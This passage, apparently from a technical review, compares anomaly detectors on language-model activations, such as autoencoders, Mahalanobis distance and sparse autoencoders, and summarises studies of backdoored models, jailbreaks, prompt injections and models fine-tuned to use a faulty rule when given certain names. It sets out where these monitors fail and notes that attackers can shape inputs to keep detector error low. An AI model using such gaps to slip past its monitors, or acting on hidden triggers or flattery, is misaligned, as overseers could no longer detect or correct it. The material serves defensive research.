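| Average benign error from A | 25 | 0.0025 |
| Average benign error from B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Threshold for 1% false alarms | 166 | 1.7 |
| Average error of the anomaly | 50 | 25 |
| Share of such anomalies caught | 2% | Nearly 100% |

With raw values, ordinary fluctuations in A hide a very unusual value of B. Training has the same problem, since A accounts for 99% of the raw loss and reproducing B more accurately barely reduces it. The table assumes that scaling leaves the relative accuracy unchanged. In practice, an autoencoder trained on scaled values would probably reproduce B better, and might then also reproduce some of the anomaly's shift.

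Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation does not help detect an unusual combination of values across dimensions. In the two-sensor example, both readings have a variance of about 2, so scaling shrinks them equally. The pair (1, −1) then has a squared distance of 1 from the mean, compared with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 200.

Whitening rotates and scales the data until every direction has a variance of 1, which does expose this pair. But it also removes the information PCA uses to choose a subspace, because every subspace of a given dimension then leaves the same average error on benign data. An engineer can avoid this by scaling each dimension of the activations separately, without rotating them, before training, and then using the weighted residual score described earlier.

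### A signal in low-variance dimensions

Scaling matters more if anomalies mainly affect dimensions that hardly vary in benign use. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports that the most useful differences appear in these dimensions, though its detector is not an autoencoder.

1. Run the prompt through the model and record every layer's activation at the last token.
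2. Subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's, which shows how the vector changes between layers.
3. Subtract the benign mean from each dimension of this change and divide by the benign standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score.
4. Put the layer scores on a common scale and compute the Mahalanobis distance of the whole list from its benign mean.
5. Flag the prompt if this distance exceeds a threshold.

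All the benign statistics come from 200 clean examples. That is far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 4,096-dimensional activations, but enough to estimate a standard deviation for each dimension. The list of layer scores has only 28 to 48 entries, so the detector can account for their correlations, with a correction for the small sample.

Min and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 14 different backdoors, one at a time, and compared the full detector with a version that used only a layer near the end of the network.

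| Model | Attacks missed, one layer | Attacks missed, all layers | False positives, one layer | False positives, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Much of the failure on Llama-3 and the larger Qwen model comes from one backdoor, whose attacks the full detector missed about 77% of the time. Min and colleagues exclude these two cases from their main averages because the models also misbehaved on clean inputs. Without these cases, the miss rates are 4.2% and 1.3%.

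These results fit the claim about low-variance dimensions, but they do not measure how much the scaling itself contributed. The false positive rates are also high for an alarm. The threshold was meant to give a rate of 10%, but most of the actual rates were higher, partly because 200 examples are too few to set it precisely.

Low-variance directions do contribute to reconstruction error, and in PCA they make up the whole residual. But the directions with the most variance within that residual still contribute most to the error, and a nonlinear autoencoder adds further error by reconstructing the high-variance dimensions imperfectly. If Min and colleagues are right, scoring an autoencoder by plain squared error gives the least weight to the dimensions that matter most.

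### Which layer

The best layer varies between models and between kinds of anomaly. For the 14 backdoors in Llama-3, Min and colleagues found it anywhere from layer 3 to layer 29 of 32. In Gemma-2, it was in the last third of the network for 11 of the 14.

They also tested jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email). Jailbreaks mostly stood out in early layers and prompt injections in middle ones. Wójcik and colleagues found that the most informative layer also depended on the attack in image classifiers. It was usually one of the final layers, but an earlier one was better for the simplest attack.

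These comparisons all used known anomalies. An engineer with only benign data cannot make them, and therefore has a reason to monitor several layers. There are three main ways to do this:

- **A separate autoencoder for each layer.** This keeps layers with large activations from dominating the others. But if each of 32 layers has its own alarm with a 1% false positive rate, and the alarms are independent, about 28% of benign inputs will set off at least one. The engineer has to set a threshold for the combined score instead.
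- **One autoencoder for all layers joined together.** It can learn how the layers depend on each other. However, 32 layers of 4,096 numbers make an input of 131,072 numbers, which requires a great deal of benign data.
- **A short summary of each layer, followed by one model of the summaries.** Min and colleagues use one number per layer. This needs little data, but the second model cannot recover anything that the summaries omit.

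### Which token

A prompt of 100 tokens produces 100 activations at each layer. Averaging them gives one vector per prompt, but it dilutes an anomaly that affects a single token. Suppose one token's activation moves by ten benign standard deviations along some direction. The average moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation. If the tokens vary independently, the average's benign standard deviation is also a tenth of a single token's, so the anomaly moves the average by just one of its own standard deviations, which is within normal variation.

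Scoring every token and taking the largest error preserves the departure, but a 100-token prompt then has 100 chances to cause a false alarm. If errors are independent and 1% of benign tokens exceed the threshold, the detector would flag 63% of benign prompts. Flagging only 1% of them would require a threshold that about 1 in 10,000 benign tokens exceeds.

Many detectors use only the activation at the last token of the prompt. This activation can contain information from all the earlier tokens, and the model uses it to produce the first word of its answer. Chat prompts often end with the same formatting tokens, so using the last token also avoids much of the variation between words, which produced many separate clusters in earlier measurements. These detectors can miss an anomaly that affects an earlier token but leaves little trace at the end, or one that begins only while the model is writing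 its answer.

### Code width and the number of examples

The code dimension is as hard to choose for activations as for images, because reconstruction errors on benign examples do not indicate when a code is too wide. The number of examples also limits the choice. Once the mean is subtracted, 200 activations span at most 199 dimensions, so PCA with a code of 199 or more numbers reproduces all of them exactly, whatever their structure.

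A nonlinear autoencoder also reaches this point easily. An autoencoder for 4,096-dimensional activations, with one layer on each side of a 256-number code, has about 2.1 million weights, whereas 200 examples contain only about 800,000 numbers. Recording every token provides more vectors, but tokens from the same prompt are related, so 10,000 tokens from 100 prompts contain less variety than 10,000 separate prompts.

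### Four detectors on backdoored Llama models

In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) compared an autoencoder with simpler detectors on language-model activations. They used versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with backdoors activated by a trigger word. They fitted an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, PCA and a Mahalanobis detector to the last token's activations at layer 9 on benign inputs. A fifth detector raised an alarm if any of the four did.

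Their "accuracy" is the share of harmful inputs that a detector caught, so it does not include false alarms.

| Detector | Llama-2, caught | Llama-2, AUROC | Llama-3, caught | Llama-3, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Variational autoencoder | 100% | 0.90 | 92% | 0.78 |
| PCA | 99% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.63 | 100% | 0.89 |
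| Any of the four | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.66 |

The AUROC implies that the perfect detection rates came with many false positives. A detector that catches every anomaly while flagging a share f of benign inputs has an AUROC of at least 1 − f. If the AUROC and detection rate come from the same scores, the autoencoder on Llama-3 must have flagged at least 24% of benign inputs to catch all the harmful ones, and the combined detector at least 34%.

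The ranking also changed between models. On Llama-2, the autoencoder and PCA were almost equal and Mahalanobis distance was much worse. On Llama-3, the autoencoder was far better than PCA, but Mahalanobis distance was better still. The two tests used different triggers, datasets and fine-tuning, so the cause of the change is unclear. Chaudhary and Barez chose layer 9 because it was informative about backdoors, which an engineer without examples of the backdoor could not have known.

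They also trained the detectors on attention patterns, which describe how strongly each token draws on the others. The autoencoder's AUROC was 0.84 on Llama-2 and 0.79 on Llama-3, compared with 0.86 and 0.85 for Mahalanobis distance.

### Reconstructing safety scores

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher AUROC for its Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder, which is designed for models that take both images and text. This autoencoder reconstructs a short list of safety scores, one per layer, rather than activations.

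1. At each layer, train a linear classifier to estimate from the activation how likely the input is to be unsafe. The training data are 100 pairs of safe and unsafe questions with matching images.
2. Keep the layers where this classifier is at least 90% accurate on test questions.
3. Compute the scores of 320 safe inputs and train the autoencoder to reconstruct these lists.
4. Flag any new input whose list has a large reconstruction error.

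The scores therefore required unsafe examples, although none of them were jailbreaks. The autoencoder was trained only on safe inputs, but the first stage had already used unsafe questions to select directions in the activations. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work with only benign data.

Liang and colleagues tested five kinds of jailbreak on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. The average AUROC was 0.9999 on all three models. With a different set of safe test inputs, the average fell to 0.980, 0.982 and 0.968. The lowest AUROC for a single kind of jailbreak was then 0.891.

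They also replaced parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. These are average AUROCs over the five jailbreaks:

| Version | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Safety scores and autoencoder | 0.9999 |
| Safety scores, with a threshold for each layer | 0.710–0.879 |
| Features from an earlier detector, with the autoencoder | 0.629–0.813 |
| Raw activations from all layers, with the autoencoder | 0.151–0.483 |

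The method in the last row is the closest to an ordinary autoencoder trained only on benign inputs, and it did worse than chance on every model. A typical jailbreak had a smaller reconstruction error than a typical safe input. One possible reason is that the safe test inputs came from a different dataset than the training inputs, so the autoencoder may have reconstructed them poorly too. Another is that the autoencoder's input was very long and it was trained on only a few hundred examples. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

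The second row is weaker evidence that the autoencoder is necessary. As Liang and colleagues describe it, the threshold rule outputs only yes or no, which limits its AUROC. Jailbreaks had higher safety scores than safe inputs on average across the layers, so the average of the scores, or their Mahalanobis distance from the benign mean, would have been a fairer comparison.

### Learning from truthful answers

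Wagner's (2025) master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Unmasking Hidden Defects in AI with Anomaly Detection in LLM Representation Space*, applies the method to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. The autoencoder learns only from truthful answers. Its inputs come from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to.

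Wagner reports that hallucinations appear as anomalies at particular tokens, especially in the middle and late layers. An autoencoder that scored single tokens did better than baselines that scored whole sequences, which is consistent with the dilution argument. It detected severe factual errors more reliably than minor or incomplete ones. Wagner reports effective transfer across tasks and models, but lists transfer between models as an open problem, along with choosing the threshold and the layer.

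This approach needs labels too, because somebody has to decide which answers are truthful. Sorting the answers also produces a set of false ones, which could be used to train a supervised detector without further labelling. Training on truthful answers alone makes most sense if future errors are likely to differ from those already collected.

Min and colleagues had much less success with false answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, their layer-based score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.567 on Llama-3, 0.580 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.475 on Gemma-2. The layer scores varied more for wrong answers, with about one and a half times the variance in the layers where the difference was clear, but they were not consistently higher. A detector that measures distance from the benign average is poorly suited to that pattern. The score also covers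 only the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, while Wagner's autoencoder learned from the answers themselves.

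## Comparison with other benign-only detectors, and what an alarm means

An engineer who has only benign activations can fit many detectors besides an autoencoder. In Chaudhary and Barez's comparison, the autoencoder did best on one Llama model and Mahalanobis distance did best on the other. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on six language models. The detectors it introduces use a sparse autoencoder, which restricts the code by limiting how many units are active at once rather than by making the code narrow.

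### A code that is wide but mostly zero

A sparse autoencoder has a code longer than its input, but training keeps most of the code at zero. For an activation a, the code z and the reconstruction â are

z = max(0, W_E a + b_E)

â = W_D z + b_D

and training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_d)

Researchers call each entry of the code a feature, and a feature is active when it is above zero. A larger λ increases the penalty on active features, so the network uses fewer of them. For LLaMA3 8B, Chen and colleagues turned activations of 4,096 numbers into codes of 16,384 features, of which 66 were active on average.

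Without the penalty, a code this wide could copy any activation exactly. Every number x equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x), so two features per input dimension, 8,192 in all, are enough. But this copy has about 4,096 features active at once, which the penalty discourages.

The machine with three sensors, whose benign readings lie on a cross, shows how sparsity helps. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one feature for each of the four arms and keeps only the largest. It returns (3, 0, 0) unchanged but turns the blend (3, 4, 0), which a linear autoencoder would reproduce, into (0, 4, 0). The error is 9, the squared distance to the cross. If it could keep two features, it would return the blend unchanged too, so the number of active features limits what it can reproduce, as the code dimension does in a linear autoencoder.

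Sparsity does not remove the blind spot along each arm, since (300, 0, 0) also has zero error. When dozens of features are active together, the decoder can also combine familiar features in ways that never occur in benign data. Besides measuring reconstruction error, a detector can therefore look for features that benign data never activate, or for familiar features that are active at unusual strengths.

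### Six language models and safe data only

For each model, Chen and colleagues recorded about 206,000 activations of safe responses, taken at the last token of the model's own answer in one middle or late layer. The responses came from mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions, and from the safe parts of three safety benchmarks, including refusals of harmful requests. They fitted each detector to 80% of these activations and tested it on the rest and on about 314,000 unsafe examples from the same three benchmarks. Drawing both safe and unsafe examples from these benchmarks makes it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising a dataset, although someone still had to label the safe examples.

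The simpler of their two detectors, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the safe activations and compute their codes.
2. Divide the codes into 50 to 200 clusters.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often in the safe data, between 25 and 400 of the 16,384.
4. Find the cluster centre nearest to a new input's code, and add up the absolute differences between the two over the kept features.

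The other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster. On four of the models, it also slightly adjusts the encoder and decoder for each cluster. Its score is the reconstruction error.

The table compares their AUROCs with those of four other methods. A Gaussian mixture models the safe data with several ellipsoids instead of one. Deep SVDD trains an encoder to map safe inputs close to a fixed point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

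| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Deep SVDD | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.389 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.475 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.389 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.535 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.665 | 0.983 |
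| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.507 | 0.982 |

FreqMask-KM beat Mahalanobis distance on LLaMA3 but lost to it on Gemma 4. Averaged over the five larger models, the first four methods score between 0.893 and 0.909, so the choice among them matters less than the choice of model.

The detection rates are less encouraging. With a threshold that flags 5% of safe responses, FreqMask-KM caught 45.7% of unsafe ones on LLaMA3, Mahalanobis distance caught 40.9% and the supervised probe caught 90.5%. On each of the five larger models, the best benign-only method caught between 46% and 73%. Where attacks are rare, even a 5% false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones. The probe's advantage depends on having training examples of the kinds of unsafe input it will face, and this test included no kinds that were missing from its training data.

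### The missing autoencoder baseline

Chen and colleagues claim that a single compressed representation of all the data, like the one a standard autoencoder learns, performs much worse than their approach. Their evidence comes from Deep SVDD and CVDD, a related method that uses several centres and averaged 0.692 on the larger models. Neither uses reconstruction error. Deep SVDD's encoder starts from the weights of an autoencoder, but its later training only pulls safe inputs towards a chosen point. An encoder that mapped every input to that point would meet this goal perfectly and detect nothing. The appendices don't describe an ordinary autoencoder scored by its reconstruction error, so we can't tell from this comparison how one would rank.

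The nearest substitute is LearnedMask-LoRA, whose score is a reconstruction error. It had the highest average of all the benign-only methods, 0.909, but without its adjustments for each cluster, the average falls to about 0.86, which is lower than for Mahalanobis distance. On GPT-oss, the adjustments reduced the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.818, so Chen and colleagues left them out for that model.

The paper attributes its results to "local sparsity", meaning that similar inputs activate mostly the same few features. Within a typical cluster, about 20 principal components captured 90% of the variance of the selected features on LLaMA3, Qwen3 and GPT-oss, compared with 43 to 78 for the whole code. This fits the earlier evidence that activations form many small groups. It is less clear whether a detector has to use this structure, since Mahalanobis distance does nearly as well without it. A version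 of FreqMask-KM that selected the most active features separately in each cluster averaged 0.790, against 0.904 with one selection for all clusters.

Selecting features, rather than using all of them, raised the AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma 4, but by at most 0.010 on the other three large models. Chen and colleagues prove that features with no information about safety can hide a useful one. Suppose that, along one feature, unsafe inputs always lie 2 units further from their cluster centre than safe ones do. Another 10,000 features each have a 1% chance of being active with strength 1, whether the input is safe or not. About 100 of these are active at a time, give or take 10, so their sum varies by much more than 2. The useful feature alone gives an AUROC of 1, but the sum over all the features gives about 0.56.

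### Settings chosen with the help of unsafe examples

Chen and colleagues trained the detectors on safe data but chose their settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to calculate. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM reached an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters, 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3, with 100 clusters, its AUROC was 0.915 when it kept 200 features and 0.383 when it kept 25. On GPT-oss and Gemma 4, by contrast, it did best with few features.

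Chen and colleagues did not tune the layer in this way, but the choice of layer also affected their results. In a separate test on jailbreaks, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.956 at layer 25 of LLaMA3, the layer used in the main test, and 0.799 at layer 24. They trained a new sparse autoencoder for each layer but kept the other settings they had chosen for layer 25, so the gap may be exaggerated.

### Models trained to answer in two ways

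Unsafe requests often differ from ordinary ones in topic and wording. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a 2025 paper from the research group EleutherAI, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose studied a subtler anomaly, in which a model answers the same kind of question by a different rule. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names similar in role to "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The questions covered arithmetic, geography, science and the sentiment of texts, among other subjects.

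The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to separate answers given under the faulty rule from correct ones, on harder questions with twelve other names of each type.

In an earlier version of the data, every trusted prompt mentioned Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did the same or worse on every dataset except modular addition. Some of its earlier success had apparently come from detecting the name in the prompt rather than a difference in how the model produced its answer.

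These are the AUROCs on some of the datasets, averaged over the detectors:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked across all the tasks and both models. Some detectors failed on Llama because that model had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere and science questions. But it had learned to do so on the population and sentiment questions, where detection was also close to chance.

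Switching detectors rarely helped on difficult tasks. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours. It correlated at 0.60 with the AUROC of a detector based on the estimated effect of each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) on the answer. That detector sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. Johnston and colleagues did not test an ordinary autoencoder, but their results suggest that replacing one activation-based score with another may not help much when the activations barely differ.

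### New features or unusual strengths

Johnston and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on Llama. For each test prompt, they counted the active features that had never been active on a trusted prompt. This count separated the two modes almost perfectly on addition, with an average AUROC of 0.998 across layers. Across all datasets it averaged 0.737, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance, and the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.99. The sparse autoencoders came from the original Llama model, not the fine-tuned versions, so they may have lacked features for what fine-tuning added.

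In Chen and colleagues' data, the distance-based score must have come mostly from how strongly features were active, rather than from which ones were active. For each cluster, they listed the features active in more than half of the safe inputs and those active in more than half of the unsafe inputs. In a typical cluster, at least 94% of the features on either list were on both.

However, this analysis covered only the features that FreqMask-KM keeps, those most often active on safe data. A rare feature that only unsafe inputs activate would usually be missing from both lists. The overlap explains how FreqMask-KM works, but it does not show that unsafe inputs activate no new features.

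### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

An input unlike the benign training data may be harmful, or it may be a harmless request of a kind missing from that data. Chen and colleagues tested this with two benign datasets that the detectors had not trained on, HellaSwag (completions of everyday descriptions) and a set of conversations with a helpful assistant. They first kept the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe responses, then recalibrated the detector with a few labelled examples.

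| Model | New benign inputs flagged | After recalibration | AUROC with new benign inputs | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% | 0.522 | 0.973 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 0.712 | 0.978 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.386 | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.454 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.265 | 0.986 |

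Before recalibration, FreqMask-KM flagged most of the new benign inputs on four of the six models. On three models, the AUROC was worse than chance when the test included the new domains. If a tenth of Gemma 4's benign traffic came from such domains, the overall false positive rate would rise from 5% to 10.7%, and that tenth would cause 58% of the false alarms. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator might respond by raising the threshold, which would also let more unsafe inputs through.

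Recalibration works because unsafe and new benign inputs tend to fall into different clusters. Depending on the model, two to nine clusters contained half of the unsafe inputs and one to three contained half of the new benign ones, and these two groups of clusters never overlapped. Chen and colleagues rescaled the score separately in each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new benign ones (roughly 3,100 and 540 examples). About ten examples of each kind were enough to improve the AUROC on every model.

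This is a large improvement for little labelling, but the detector no longer uses only benign data. The new benign inputs in the test came from the same two datasets as the recalibration data. A third kind of benign request might land in clusters that the procedure had marked as unsafe or had no labelled examples for.

### JailDAM and the medical questions

JailDAM, a jailbreak detector for models that read both images and text, has the same difficulty. Its autoencoder reconstructs embeddings from CLIP, a separate network that turns images and text into vectors, rather than activations from the model it protects. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports JailDAM's results on a test that included unfamiliar benign data, such as questions about medical images.

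| Benign test data | AUROC | Precision | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| With unseen benign datasets | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks, but many more of its alarms were false. Precision depends on how many benign examples a test contains, so the fall in AUROC is the fairer measure. The reported figures do not separate the medical questions from the other new data.

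The original benchmark made the task look easy because all its benign examples came from one dataset. Plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.994 on it with activations from LLaVA, one of the protected models, and 0.977 with embeddings from another external network. A detector can achieve such scores by recognising that one dataset, even if it cannot tell an attack from a medical question.

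### Comparing a benign model with a malicious one

One remedy is to train two autoencoders, one on benign examples and the other on malicious ones, and subtract their reconstruction errors:

s(x) = s_benign(x) − s_malicious(x)

An ordinary request has a low benign error and a high malicious error, so its score is negative. A familiar kind of attack has the opposite pattern. With invented errors of 1 for familiar inputs and 6 for unfamiliar ones, the scores are:

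| Input | Benign error | Malicious error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Familiar kind of attack | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| First medical question | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| New kind of attack | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The benign autoencoder's error alone gives the medical question and both attacks the same score. The difference between the benign and malicious autoencoders' errors separates the medical question from the familiar attack, but not from the new one. It can catch a new attack only if the malicious autoencoder reproduces the attack better than the benign one does, which requires the attack to bear some resemblance to those used in training.

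The same paper tested this on a harder benchmark, with a mixture of benign sources and one family of attacks held out of training. AUROC rose from 78.9% for the original JailDAM to 91.5% for the two autoencoders. The share of attacks caught rose from 70.6% to 93.4%, while the false positive rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%. At these thresholds, most of the benefit came from catching more attacks, although the aim was to stop the detector from rejecting unfamiliar benign inputs.

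The researchers got a better result still by replacing the autoencoders and the CLIP embeddings. They trained a small network to separate benign from malicious activations of LLaVA, then compared an input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest benign dataset with its distance to the nearest malicious one. The average AUROC at the best layer was 98.6%, with a false positive rate of 15.2%.

All these versions need malicious examples. A contrastive detector recognised some attack methods that were held out of its training data, but it failed on conversations that became harmful gradually over several turns. It detected these much better once the training data included five to ten of them.

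### Harmful behaviour with ordinary activations

Harmful behaviour can also produce activations well within the normal range. A model that writes a payment reminder for a fraudster may do almost exactly what it does for an honest company. The harm depends on who sends the reminder, which cannot be detected from the activations if the prompt gives no hint of it. A fault that is common in the benign data is just as hard to detect. If a model flatters its users in most of the conversations used to train the autoencoder, flattery will count as normal.

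In other cases the activations contain the necessary information, but not in a form that a benign-only detector can use. On Qwen2 1.5B, none of Chen and colleagues' benign-only methods reached an AUROC of 0.80. They attribute this to the quality of that model's activations, yet the supervised probe reached 0.982 using features computed from the same activations. The unsafe inputs must have differed consistently from the safe ones, but in a way that was not unusual enough, compared with the safe data, for the benign-only methods to separate them well. On all six models, unsafe inputs also tended to lie closer to the centre than safe ones in some clusters.

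The sentiment questions of Johnston and colleagues may be another example. Llama had learned to apply the faulty rule, but its activations scored about the same when it applied the rule as when it answered correctly. An AUROC near 0.5 could mean that both sets of activations looked ordinary, or that the harder questions and new names made both look strange. The second possibility is a particular concern for the population questions, where the correct answers also changed from always "true" in the trusted data to always "false" in the test.

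More benign data would not necessarily help a detector catch unsafe inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough safe examples and accurate clustering, FreqMask-KM makes nearly the same decisions on safe inputs as an ideal version with access to the whole safe distribution. They note that this ideal detector may still miss unsafe inputs, because its detection rate depends on the distribution of unsafe inputs, which it never learns from. Attackers can also optimise harmful inputs to keep a detector's error low, so results on fixed test sets do not measure its resistance to such attacks.
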